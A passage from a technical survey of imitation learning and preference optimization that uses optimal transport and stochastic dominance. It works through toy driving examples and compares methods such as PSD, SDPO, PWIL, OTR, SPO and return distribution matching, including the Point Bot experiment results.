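In practice the total rarely reaches zero, but a small total still limits how far the imitator falls short. If the total is $\epsilon$, then for any non-negative weights that sum to 1, the imitator's average shortfall is at most $\epsilon$ when its trips and the demonstrations are each sorted by weighted cost and compared position by position. A pair's shortfall in weighted cost is never more than the sum of its shortfalls on the separate features, so the average under the transport coupling is at most $\epsilon$. With a single number per trip, the sorted pairing has the smallest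 average shortfall of any pairing, so its average is also at most $\epsilon$.

For example, the imitator that takes the (4, 4) route once in a hundred trips and otherwise alternates between (2, 7) and (7, 2) has a total of 0.02, so nobody loses more than 0.02 on average at matching positions. This is a stronger statement than one about expected returns, because gains at some positions don't cancel losses at others.

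These guarantees assume that we know both distributions exactly. The size of a positive total also depends on units. Measuring time in smaller units would make every shortfall on time numerically larger, but a total of zero would stay zero.

The objective also stops rewarding improvement once the total reaches zero. Without a margin, the exact copy and the even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) both score 0. Adding the margin of 1 that Ziebart and colleagues use raises the copy's total to 2 and the improved mix's to 1, so training would favour the improved mix. With the margin, however, reaching zero requires beating each partner by a full unit on every feature, which is more than dominance requires.

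### From pairs to a better policy

A training round of this kind has four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the cost features of each trajectory.
2. Compute the cost of pairing each trajectory with each demonstration.
3. Solve the transport problem.
4. Change the policy so that trajectories which raise the total become less likely.

The program then repeats the round with fresh trajectories, because the best coupling changes as the policy does.

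The obvious method for step 4, penalizing each trajectory by its cost under the coupling, can raise the average cost. Suppose the imitator makes ten trips, seven fast ones at (2, 8) and three by the (4, 4) route. Five of the fast trips pair with the fast demonstrations at zero cost, and the other two pair with slow demonstrations at 6 each. The three (4, 4) trips also pair with slow demonstrations, at 2 each. The total is 18, or 1.8 per trip. A fast trip costs about 1.7 on average and a (4, 4) trip costs 2, so the penalty would train the imitator to drive fast even more often. But with eight fast trips and two by the (4, 4) route, the average rises to 2.2 per trip, because the extra fast trip has to pair with a slow demonstration.

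What matters is the *marginal* cost of a trajectory, meaning how much the total changes when that trajectory becomes slightly more common. Linear programming supplies these numbers as a by-product. The transport problem has a twin, its *dual*, with the same optimal value:

$$\max_{f,g}\;\sum_i p_i f_i+\sum_j q_j g_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i+g_j\le c_{ij}\ \text{ for all } i,j .$$

Here $f_i$ is the marginal cost of trajectory $i$, up to a constant shared by all trajectories. In the example, $f$ is 4 higher for the fast trip than for the (4, 4) trip, so the update goes in the right direction.

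The policy can then follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{total}=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[f(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory $\tau$. The logarithm splits into one term per action plus terms for how the world responds, and the latter don't depend on $\theta$. So the program needs no model of traffic, only the probabilities that its own policy gave to the actions. The drawback is that the signal arrives once per trajectory, after the whole batch has finished, and doesn't indicate which turn was to blame.

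Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) also use a policy gradient in stochastically dominant preference optimization (SDPO), their method for learning from rankings, but take a more indirect route. They sample a batch of outputs and go through the users in random order. For each user, they move probability to that user's best-ranked output from outputs that every user ranks below it. The result is a target distribution $\pi^*$ over the batch, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ trains to maximise

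$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i \pi^*(y_i)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th output in the batch. An output that no other output beats in every ranking keeps its probability in the target, so training has no reason to eliminate it.

### Samples or support

Farajzadeh and colleagues describe matching the "policy samples (or support)" with demonstrations. The *support* of a policy is the set of trajectories that it can produce. The two options seem to differ in where the probabilities $p_i$ come from. With samples, the program runs the policy $N$ times and gives each trajectory a weight of $1/N$. With the support, it can use the policy's exact probabilities if the list of possible trajectories is short, such as the routes across a small town.

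Because batches are sampled, a policy whose true total is 0 can still get a positive total from some of them. For the earlier even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2), a batch of two trips has a 50% chance of containing two of the same kind. One of them must then pair with the wrong demonstration, for a total of 2.5, so the expected total is 1.25. The expected total falls to about 0.6 with ten trips per batch and about 0.2 with a hundred.

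With one trip per batch, the expected total is 2.5, the same as the average over all pairs, because the single trajectory must be paired with every demonstration. The (4, 4) route always scores 2, so it would win. An imitator trained on one trajectory at a time would therefore drift towards the compromise even with a transport objective. Small batches give consistent policies an advantage over varied ones.

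When the possible trajectories are known, we can also optimize their probabilities. Each demonstration is paired with the trajectory that has the lowest transport cost, and a trajectory's probability is the share of demonstrations paired with it. Suppose the trajectories are (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4, 4), and nine tenths of the demonstrations are fast. The solution puts 0.9 on (2, 7), 0.1 on (7, 2) and 0 on the compromise, (4, 4). This works only if the policy can produce those trajectories in any proportion, which the memoryless imitator at the bridge cannot do.

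### How hard is the matching?

As Rioux and colleagues point out, exact transport between two sets of $N$ points is a linear program with $N^2$ unknowns. A thousand trajectories against a thousand demonstrations makes a million. The usual shortcut is *entropic regularization*, which adds a penalty for couplings that are far from pairing at random:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}c_{ij}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_iq_j},$$

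with the same constraints as before. The second sum is the KL divergence between the coupling and independent draws. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* solves this version by repeated scaling. It starts from a table with entries $p_iq_je^{-c_{ij}/\lambda}$, rescales the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and alternates until both are close enough. Graphics processors do this quickly.

The shortcut blurs the matching, and with it the feature that makes the objective pluralistic. For the drivers, the regularized totals are:

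| $\lambda$ | Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) | Always (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Very large | 2.5 | 2 |

At some $\lambda$ above 6, the compromise starts to score better than the varied imitator, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the objective returns to averaging over all pairs. A total of zero also no longer has its original meaning. Rioux and colleagues note that for any positive $\lambda$, the regularized total is zero only if every possible pair has zero cost, which is the "uniformly superhuman" standard from the previous section.

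A small $\lambda$ avoids this. Rioux and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least about as fast as $\lambda\log(1/\lambda)$ times the number of features. But a small $\lambda$ can also make the table entries $e^{-c_{ij}/\lambda}$ too small for the computer to represent, which makes the plain algorithm fail. In single precision, the entry for a cost of 5 with $\lambda=0.04$ already rounds to zero.

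With a single reward function, none of this is necessary, because the optimal coupling pairs the two sorted lists in order. In 2024 Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues used this one-dimensional case to train language models. Their method, Alignment via Optimal Transport, relaxes first-order dominance into a smooth transport cost and trains the model so that the rewards of preferred answers dominate those of rejected ones.

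I don't expect computing time to be the main obstacle for most imitation tasks once each trajectory is reduced to a few cost features.

In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) solved about a thousand transport problems, each with roughly a thousand points on either side, in about a minute, while the reinforcement learning that followed took about 20 minutes. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* lists scalable transport between whole trajectories as an open problem, but comparing entire sequences of states is much harder than comparing a few totals per trip.

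Data are probably the tighter limit. The error in a transport cost estimated from $n$ samples generally shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $d$ features, so halving it takes four times as many samples with two features and about a thousand times as many with ten. Entropic regularization restores the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for a fixed $\lambda$, but only for estimating the blurred total.

The demonstrations also have to be comparable. A five-minute errand has lower costs of almost every kind than a trip across town, so we would learn nothing about driving by pairing them. Trajectories can be matched only with demonstrations of the same task, but if each task has just one demonstration, every trajectory must pair with it and the objective reduces to ordinary subdominance. Matching can therefore keep fast and slow driving separate only if the data contain several demonstrations of the same task,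 or if someone decides which tasks are similar enough to pool.

### Matching states by distance

Researchers used optimal transport for imitation learning well before PSD, mostly with a different cost. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) matches the individual situations and actions in an imitator's run with those in the demonstrations. The cost of each pairing is a distance, which is zero only for identical points and is the same in both directions. The lowest total cost is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two collections.

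A symmetric cost penalises improvement. If the cost is the sum of absolute differences, trips at (1, 7) and (3, 9) are both 2 units away from a demonstration at (2, 8). The one-sided cost is 0 for the better trip and 2 for the worse one. Dadashi and colleagues compare positions, speeds and actions instead of trip totals, but their cost also penalises a robot for running faster than its demonstrator, just as it does for running slower.

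That is a reasonable trade for many tasks. Nobody has to choose cost features or know which direction is better, and the designer often wants only a faithful copy.

PWIL needs a reward at every step, but the best coupling is known only at the end of the run. It therefore pairs greedily, matching each new situation to the nearest demonstrated one that isn't already fully matched, and the reward falls exponentially with the distance between them. In an illustration with three situations, the second is matched to the demonstrated situation that the optimal coupling gives to the third, so the total distance is 7 instead of the optimal 5. Because a greedy coupling is still a valid coupling, its total is never below the true optimal transport distance, so reducing that total lowers an upper bound on the true distance.

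Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on six simulated robots, keeping only one in 20 recorded steps from the demonstrations for all but the simplest robot. PWIL's final returns were higher than a leading adversarial method's on four robots, about the same on one and lower on one. With a single demonstration, it taught a simulated humanoid to run, scoring over 7,000, where 5,000 corresponds to standing. All the demonstrations for a robot came from a trained agent pursuing the simulation's own reward, so the experiments didn't involve conflicting aims.

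PWIL would have trouble when demonstrators have conflicting aims, because it matches one run at a time, a batch of one, against the pooled demonstrations. If half of the pool is slow driving, even a perfect copy of a fast trip has to send half of its weight to slow situations and is penalized for the distance. *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2023) makes a related point, that the common practice of joining demonstrations into one dataset treats their diversity as noise. It proposes two variants of PWIL based on *multimarginal* transport, which couples more than two distributions at once.

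Luo and colleagues' method, Optimal Transport Reward labeling (OTR), starts from a few good demonstrations and a large collection of recorded runs without rewards. It uses optimal transport to couple the states of each run with the states of one demonstration, and each state's reward is minus its transport cost under that coupling. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the labelled runs. With several demonstrations, OTR matches the run to each one separately instead of pooling them, and keeps the rewards from the match that gives the run the highest total reward.

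A fast run gets its rewards from a fast demonstration and a slow run from a slow one, and neither is penalized for differing from the other. But the trained policy doesn't have to cover both, because this version of the transport problem drops the requirement to match all the demonstrations. A policy that always drives fast would satisfy it. On standard benchmarks, OTR with one demonstration consistently matched training on the true rewards, which is impressive but is again little evidence about variety.

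PWIL and OTR also treat a run as what *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* calls a bag of states, recording which states occurred but not their order. They cannot distinguish two runs that pass through the same states in different orders unless the states include the time or the designer restricts which moments can be paired. PSD avoids this loss of information by matching whole trajectories, although totals such as time and risk also discard the order.

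### A test for dominance

The transport total can also serve as a test of a finished policy. Rioux and colleagues developed one to compare language models that have scores on several metrics. In terms of cost features, and leaving out the smoothing, their *violation ratio* is

$$\frac{\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\sum_k(x_{ik}-y_{jk})_+}{\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\sum_k|x_{ik}-y_{jk}|} .$$

The numerator is the total shortfall described earlier, and the denominator is the total difference in either direction. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and 0 means dominance. The ratio is 2/6, or 1/3, for the (4, 4) imitator and 0/1, or 0, for the even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2). A tester picks a threshold and accepts anything below it as almost dominant.

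With a finite sample, a ratio below the threshold might be due to chance. Rioux and colleagues prove that the estimated ratio is approximately normally distributed around the true one if the program uses entropic regularization and a smooth cost. The tester can then estimate the spread by recomputing the ratio on resampled data and declare dominance only if the ratio is far enough below the threshold.

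One suitable smooth cost replaces $(z)_+$ with $\log(1+e^{\beta z})$. A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend at zero, close to the one-sided cost. A small $\beta$ gives an almost straight line. The coupling doesn't affect the total when the cost is linear, so the test turns into a comparison of averages.

Rioux and colleagues tested the ratio on artificial data with five features, where they controlled how often one side beat the other, and the ratio tracked that frequency closely. They then ranked 12 language models on nine metrics, using up to 5,000 prompts, and compared the result with a ranking from ChatGPT's pairwise judgments. The multivariate test agreed with ChatGPT more closely than two methods that first combine the metrics into one number. Rioux and colleagues suggest that this is because it captures how the metrics depend on each other. That may be right, but they used $\beta=0.2$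 here, compared with values up to 8 on the artificial data, so depending on the scale of the metrics, the test may have been close to a comparison of averages. ChatGPT's judgments are also only a stand-in for human ones.

Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) use a cruder measure for SDPO. They draw 100 outputs each from the new and old policies and count how many one-to-one pairs they can form in which a given user prefers the new output. A count of 100 means the new sample dominates the old one for that user. Unlike the transport total, the count does not reflect how far a pair falls short, but it needs only a ranking of the outputs, with no features or units to choose.

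## What have experiments on pluralistic training found?

There is still little experimental evidence on training for dominance under several reward functions. Farajzadeh and colleagues (2025) claim benefits in theory and practice in the abstract of the PSD paper, but the abstract names no environments or baselines and gives no numerical results, so the claim is hard to assess. Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) give numerical results for SDPO from a single experiment in a three-page extended abstract. Interpreting these results takes some care, because a policy can do well on one measure of success and badly on another.

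### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose an old policy drives as the two groups of drivers do, with half of its trips at (2, 8) and half at (8, 2), and training replaces it with a new policy. Two customers judge the result. The hurried one puts a weight of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on risk, and the cautious one does the opposite. An evaluator could report any of these:

- the gain in average return for each customer
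- the *pairing share*, the largest share of new and old trips that the evaluator can pair one-to-one so that the customer prefers the new trip in every pair
- the *win rate*, the chance that the customer prefers a random new trip to a random old one
- *coverage*, here simply the number of distinct behaviours

In the table, the hurried customer's figure comes before the cautious customer's.

| New policy | Gain in average return | Pairing share | Win rate | Behaviours |
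|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| Always (2, 7) | 2.5, −1.5 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% | 1 |
| Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) | 0.5, 0.5 | 100%, 100% | 75%, 75% | 2 |
| Even mix of (3, 9) and (9, 3) | −1, −1 | 50%, 50% | 25%, 25% | 2 |
| Always (2, 2) | 3, 3 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 1 |

The compromise route has twice the average gain of the even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2), but only half its pairing share. Always driving fast looks perfect to the hurried customer, and its average gain across the two customers is 0.5, the same as the even mix's. An evaluator who reported only that average would therefore miss the cautious customer's loss. Coverage is the least informative measure by itself, because the mix of (3, 9) and (9, 3) keeps both ways of driving but performs them worse than before, while the (2, 2) route drops both and leaves everyone better off.

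On the same samples, the win rate can't exceed the pairing share, which follows from a theorem of Dénes Kőnig about matchings. The two are equal when all the new trips have the same return, since each then beats the same old trips. A large gap therefore means the new policy's returns are spread out.

The win rate and the pairing share also have different neutral points. If training changes nothing, the win rate is 50 percent, because a random new trip is as likely to lose as to win. The pairing share is much higher, because the evaluator chooses the pairs and can match most new trips with slightly worse old ones. With 100 trips from each policy and no ties, an unchanged policy has an average pairing share of about 92 percent, so a share of 80 percent is worse than no change.

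### How SDPO moves probability

SDPO starts from an existing policy, which in the experiment was trained by behavioural cloning on some demonstrations. Users then rank samples of its output. The aim is a new policy that dominates the old one for every user, in the ranking-based sense defined earlier.

The method rests on a short proposition. If every user ranks output $y'$ at least as high as output $y$, then moving probability from $y$ to $y'$ preserves dominance for everyone. To see why, suppose the amount moved is $\delta$. Under a reward function $r$ that is consistent with some user's ranking, the expected reward changes by

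$$\delta\,\big(r(y')-r(y)\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

Farajzadeh and colleagues illustrate the idea with two users who rank eight outputs and agree moderately. The letters here are only labels.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| User 2's rank | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the old policy produces each output an eighth of the time. A method that looks for one compromise would probably always produce B, which both users rank second. As in the earlier three-output example, this would break dominance, because the probability of user 1's favourite would drop from an eighth to zero.

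SDPO instead goes through the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from the outputs that both users rank below it. User 1's favourite is A and user 2's is F, and for both favourites those lower-ranked outputs are G and H. If user 1 comes first, A gets all the probability of G and H and ends up with 3/8, which leaves nothing to move to F. If user 2 comes first, F gets the 3/8 instead. Averaged over the two orders, the target gives A and F 1/4 each, B to E 1/8 each, and G and H nothing.

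B is also above C, D and E in both rankings, so the proposition would allow moving their probability to B. But the extended abstract describes moving probability only to a user's favourite, and B is no user's favourite. Read literally, the procedure leaves the probabilities of C, D and E unchanged, although a fuller version of the algorithm might not.

How much the policy can improve depends on how far users agree. In the paper's low-agreement example, each user ranks the other's favourite last, so neither favourite can take probability from any other output. Under the proposition, only three of the eight outputs can lose probability, compared with five in the table above. Adding users makes improvement harder, just as adding features makes trips harder to pair. Real users usually agree on some things, such as disliking a crash, which makes improvement easier. But a guarantee for every member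 of a large and varied population could leave the policy almost unchanged.

The proposition is also stricter than the definition of dominance. The mix of (2, 2) and (5, 5) dominates the demonstrations under every weighting, though no single coupling works for all weightings. The moves allowed by the proposition can't turn the demonstrations into this mix, because the hurried customer prefers (2, 8) to (5, 5) and the cautious one prefers (8, 2) to (5, 5). This matters little here, since SDPO could move all the probability to (2, 2), which is better than the mix.

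Training the policy to match the target distribution is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the target to the policy. It therefore tends to cover modes, as described earlier, and heavily penalises a policy that stops producing either A or F. The proposition guarantees dominance only for the target, and the trained network only approximates the target, so the experiment is needed to test whether the network is also dominant.

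### The Point Bot task

In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated robot whose reward function was uncertain. The robot, called Point Bot, is a single point that has to cross a flat map to a goal. The policy pushes it along the map's two axes, and drag and random disturbance also affect its motion. Grey areas of the map might represent grass, which is usually easy to cross but can hide mud or holes.

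In the 2021 version, the robot's reward estimate for crossing grey ground put a total probability of 0.7 on a bonus of 40 or 50, 0.2 on no bonus or penalty, and 0.05 each on penalties of 40 and 500. The average was a bonus of 5. Robots trained mainly for average reward went straight across, and more risk-averse ones took a longer route around the grey ground.

Farajzadeh and colleagues replace the robot's uncertainty with a disagreement between two simulated rankers. Both prefer short trajectories, but only one penalises the grey regions. The demonstrations reflect both rankers' preferences, and behavioural cloning on these demonstrations produces the initial policy. SDPO never receives the demonstrations, so the experiment tests whether the trained policy can dominate the initial policy. This is an easier standard than PSD's, which requires the policy to dominate the demonstrations.

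The experimenters compared SDPO with two other ways of improving the same initial policy. The *reward-model* baseline is idealised, because it trains directly on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards instead of estimating them. It also gets a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization), which should help it keep several behaviours.

The other baseline is self-play preference optimization (SPO), from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024). It was designed partly for raters who disagree. The policy produces several trajectories, and a person or a model compares every pair. Each trajectory's reward is the proportion of its comparisons that it wins, so SPO doesn't need a reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the winners more likely.

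Swamy and colleagues give a good reason for dropping the reward model. Suppose half of the raters prefer one option and half prefer another. Sampling noise will lead a fitted reward model to score one option slightly higher, and a policy optimized against that model will choose it almost every time, leaving half of the raters unsatisfied. SPO instead aims for a *Minimax Winner*, a distribution over behaviours whose samples raters prefer at least half of the time when compared with samples from any other distribution. If raters as a group prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *a*, no reward function can represent their preferences, and the Minimax Winner gives each option a probability of one third.

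This preserves variety when preferences are cyclic, but it doesn't protect a minority. If 51 percent of raters prefer one of two options, the Minimax Winner always chooses it. With an exact tie, every mixture of the two options is a Minimax Winner, including always choosing one of them. The rankers in Point Bot are close to an exact tie. If they count equally, every comparison on which they disagree is a draw, so SPO doesn't directly favor any particular balance between crossing the grey regions and avoiding them.

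### What the two rankers gained and lost

The gains below are in standard deviations of the initial policy's rewards. The *utilitarian gain* uses an equal mixture of the two rankers' rewards. The pairing shares use 100 trajectories from each policy.

| Measure | Reward model | SPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Gain for ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
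| Utilitarian gain | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Pairing share, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pairing share, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

Only SDPO leaves both rankers better off on average. The extended abstract doesn't identify ranker 2, but SPO's trajectories seldom avoid the grey regions, so ranker 2 is presumably the one who dislikes them.

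The pairing shares support the claim of dominance. SDPO is well above the neutral level of about 92 percent for both rankers, and a share slightly below 100 percent is compatible with true dominance because samples vary. More surprisingly, the reward-model baseline gives ranker 1 an average gain of 0.843, higher than SDPO's, but a pairing share of 79.0 percent, lower than expected from an unchanged policy. Roughly a fifth of the initial trajectories were better for ranker 1 than nearly anything the new policy produced.

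The reward-model baseline's pairing shares are also almost identical to its win rates, as expected from a policy with a single kind of outcome. Plots of 50 trajectories per method are consistent with this, and Farajzadeh and colleagues describe the reward-model policy as having collapsed completely to one mode. SPO kept both modes but rarely avoided the grey regions. SDPO covered both modes and a range of trade-offs between them, and its win rates are far below its pairing shares, as expected from varied outcomes.

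Some of those in-between trajectories may be sensible compromises. Others may be left over from the cloned policy, since SDPO keeps a trajectory unless both rankers place it below one ranker's favourite. The paper has no numerical measure of coverage. Even the share of trajectories that avoid the grey regions would have helped, because a description doesn't show whether SPO's cautious trajectories made up 2 percent of its output or 20 percent.

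### The price of protecting both

SPO's utilitarian gain is about 60 percent higher than SDPO's. SPO is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the largest total reward, even though it leaves ranker 2 worse off.

SDPO's utilitarian gain, 1.090, is larger than either ranker's gain because gains are measured in standard deviations. When two people's rewards tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the mixture, so the mixture varies less than either reward and the same improvement amounts to more standard deviations. The correlation between the rankers' rewards across the initial policy's trajectories, inferred from the table, is about −0.5, and all three columns fit this value almost exactly. The rankers' rewards therefore conflicted, but far from completely, which left SDPO some room to help both.

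If we instead take a weighted average of the two individual gains, each measured in its own standard deviations, SDPO scores higher than SPO only when ranker 2 has more than about 64 percent of the weight. With equal weights, SPO scores 0.79 and SDPO scores 0.53. SDPO is better for anyone who cares most about the worse-off ranker or thinks nobody should lose from the change.

Farajzadeh and colleagues say that SDPO guarantees improvement under any non-decreasing *social welfare function*, meaning any rule that combines everyone's welfare into one score and never lowers that score when somebody gains and nobody loses. This is true in that the score can't fall below the initial policy's if dominance holds for every user. But it doesn't guarantee a higher score than rival methods get, and SDPO doesn't beat all of them in the utilitarian column.

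The reward-model baseline probably makes the case against averaging look stronger than it is. It was trained on the rankers' true rewards, yet it has the lowest utilitarian gain of the three. SPO's result shows that policies with much higher utilitarian gain were available. Perhaps the weights were unequal, the randomness bonus reduced the gain, or the training got stuck. A baseline that did so poorly at its own objective is weak evidence of what optimizing that objective well would produce, so SPO is the more informative comparison.

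The experiment is also very small, with one environment and two simulated, perfectly consistent rankers. Ranker 2's increase from −0.223 under SPO to 0.438 under SDPO is large enough to be encouraging, but the extended abstract gives no error bars or number of training runs, and another random seed might change the result considerably. The abstract also reports no ablations, which would remove one part of the method at a time, so it's unclear how much of SDPO's variety comes from the dominance rule and how much from the mode-covering objective. Testing the same objective with a different target could separate the two.

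### Larger and independent tests

No independent replication of PSD or SDPO, and no full-length SDPO paper, appears to have been published by October 2026. The same group's subdominance experiments, including those in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, were larger but did not measure variety.

Swamy and colleagues, a different group, provide some evidence on the problem, though not on this remedy. In simulated control tasks, they combined the preferences of several sub-populations into a set that no single reward function could explain. Their reward-model baseline always converged to a deterministic policy, which agrees with the collapse in Point Bot. SPO consistently found the Minimax Winner, which suggests that it can maintain a mixture when its objective requires one. Its neglect of ranker 2 may therefore have more to do with the objective than with poor training.

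Other groups have begun to train with stochastic dominance, for different purposes. The method in *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest to SDPO. It also improves an existing policy by comparing whole distributions over several objectives. Training reduces the largest violation of dominance relative to the current policy. Under some regularity assumptions, it reaches a point where no available policy can improve on the current one by more than a small $\epsilon$. But the method compares joint distribution functions, as Röpke and colleagues do, so meeting its standard would not show that every user is at least as well off.

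The other related papers don't test for plurality. Wu and colleagues infer a distribution over rewards from demonstrations while reducing violations of first-order dominance, in order to capture attitudes to risk. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies dominance to language models, requiring the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. It uses a single cost, which in effect gives everyone affected by the model the same ranking of harms.

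## How do methods that compare return distributions under one reward differ?

Several methods give each trajectory a single score and compare the distributions of those scores using stochastic dominance or optimal transport. This captures more than the average return, but most of these methods were designed to address risk, and two different behaviours can receive identical scores.

If time and risk count equally, a fast trip with (time, risk) of (2, 8) and a slow trip at (8, 2) both average 5, so the demonstrations all have the same return. An imitator that always takes a (5, 5) route or always drives fast would match their return distribution exactly.

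The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each imitator's weighted costs and the demonstrations'. Each trip has one weighted cost, so this distance is the average gap between the two lists after sorting both.

| Imitator | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 |
| Always (5, 5) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Always fast, at (2, 8) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Memoryless: half (5, 5), a quarter each (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 0 | 1.2 |
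| Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unequal weights reveal the lost behaviours in these cases, but not in all. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a trip at (7, 11) has a weighted sum of 7.4, the same as a slow trip at (8, 2). An even mix of (2, 8) and (7, 11) therefore has a distance of 0 from the demonstrations, although it contains no careful trips.

In the last row, the imitator improves on both groups of drivers, but this distance is symmetric, like PWIL's, and so penalises the improvement.

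### Matching the whole return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli's method, *return distribution matching*, minimises exactly this distance. Its main version assumes that the designer knows the demonstrator's reward function $r$ and wants to copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk. An investor's profit, for example, is easy to measure, but how much risk the investor will accept for it is not. If $\eta_r^{\pi}$ is the return distribution of a policy and $\eta_r^{D}$ the demonstrator's, the objective is

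$$\min_{\pi}\; W\big(\eta_r^{\pi},\,\eta_r^{D}\big).$$

If the distance between the two return distributions is at most $\epsilon$, the average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the averages of the worst tenth of returns differ by at most $10\epsilon$. The variances are also close, and neither distribution has to dominate the other.

A stricter comparison requires the imitator to give each possible return the right probability. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can take an infeasible amount of data. In one task with 11 situations and 10 steps, just under a billion demonstrations would still leave an expected error of at least 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it treats two nearly equal returns as nearly the same.

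The imitator also needs memory, as at the courier's bridge. In the proof, chance first gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the demonstrator then chooses between 1 and 0 so that the total is always 1. A memoryless imitator can't tell which reward it has already received. If it chooses 0 with probability $\alpha$, its total is 0 with probability $\alpha/2$, 2 with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$, and 1 otherwise. The distance from the demonstrator's constant 1 is

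$$\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}=\frac12$$

for every $\alpha$.

The imitator only has to remember its running total of reward, which takes less memory than the whole history. In each situation, it can choose each action as often as the demonstrator did there with the same total and the same number of steps completed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this reproduces the demonstrator's return distribution exactly. Rounding each reward to a multiple of $\theta$ keeps the number of possible totals manageable and introduces an error of at most $H\theta$ in the distance between return distributions over $H$ steps.

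Remembering the running total may not be enough to keep the drivers' behaviours separate. In the two-leg example, a fast leg has costs (1, 4) and a slow leg has costs (4, 1). With equal weights, the total at the bridge is 2.5 after either leg, so the imitator would still mix fast and slow legs within a trip. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.3 after a fast leg and 3.7 after a slow one, so the imitator could drive the second leg the same way as the first.

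Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the running total added to the situation. RS-KT is for tasks where the program knows how the world responds to each action. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the recordings and uses linear programming to find a policy with the closest one. The number of demonstrations it needs grows as

$$\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

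for an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, however many situations and actions there are.

RS-KT uses the demonstrators' returns but ignores the actions that produced them, which is a drawback for anyone who cares about behaviours. With equal weights, the two groups of drivers would have identical trip costs, and any policy whose trips all cost 5 would be a correct answer.

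The experiments used 50 randomly generated tasks for each setting. With two situations, two actions, five steps and a demonstrator with memory, the average distances after 10,000 demonstrations were 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary behavioural cloning. Ordinary cloning had barely improved from 0.072 after 300 demonstrations. When the demonstrator had no memory, ordinary cloning did best, because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

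With 300 situations, RS-BC's distance stayed near 0.17 however many demonstrations it received. The error in the return distribution estimate that RS-KT relies on fell from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.008 with 10,000. The experimenters did not run the rest of RS-KT at this size, but its final error can be at most twice the estimate's error. None of the tests used real recordings.

### Learning a reward under which the demonstrator dominates

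When the reward is unknown, matching distributions leaves open which reward to use. Wu and colleagues add that a distance between return distributions doesn't express the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that the demonstrator does better than the learner under the inferred reward. Their method, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (DistIRL, ICML 2026), therefore requires the demonstrator's returns to dominate the learner's. PSD instead requires the imitator's returns to dominate those of the demonstrations.

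DistIRL also treats the reward as random. The same action in the same situation can bring a different reward each time, and the program learns a distribution of rewards for each combination. Let $F_D(z)$ be the probability that the demonstrator's return is at most $z$, and $F_\pi(z)$ the same for the learner. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_D(z)-F_\pi(z)\big)_+\,dz+\mathcal H(\pi)+\psi(r).$$

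The integral measures violations of the demonstrator's dominance. $\mathcal H(\pi)$ encourages randomness in the policy, and $\psi(r)$ penalises reward distributions far from a prior guess. The reward player is optimised to remove violations, while the policy player is optimised to create them by outperforming the demonstrator.

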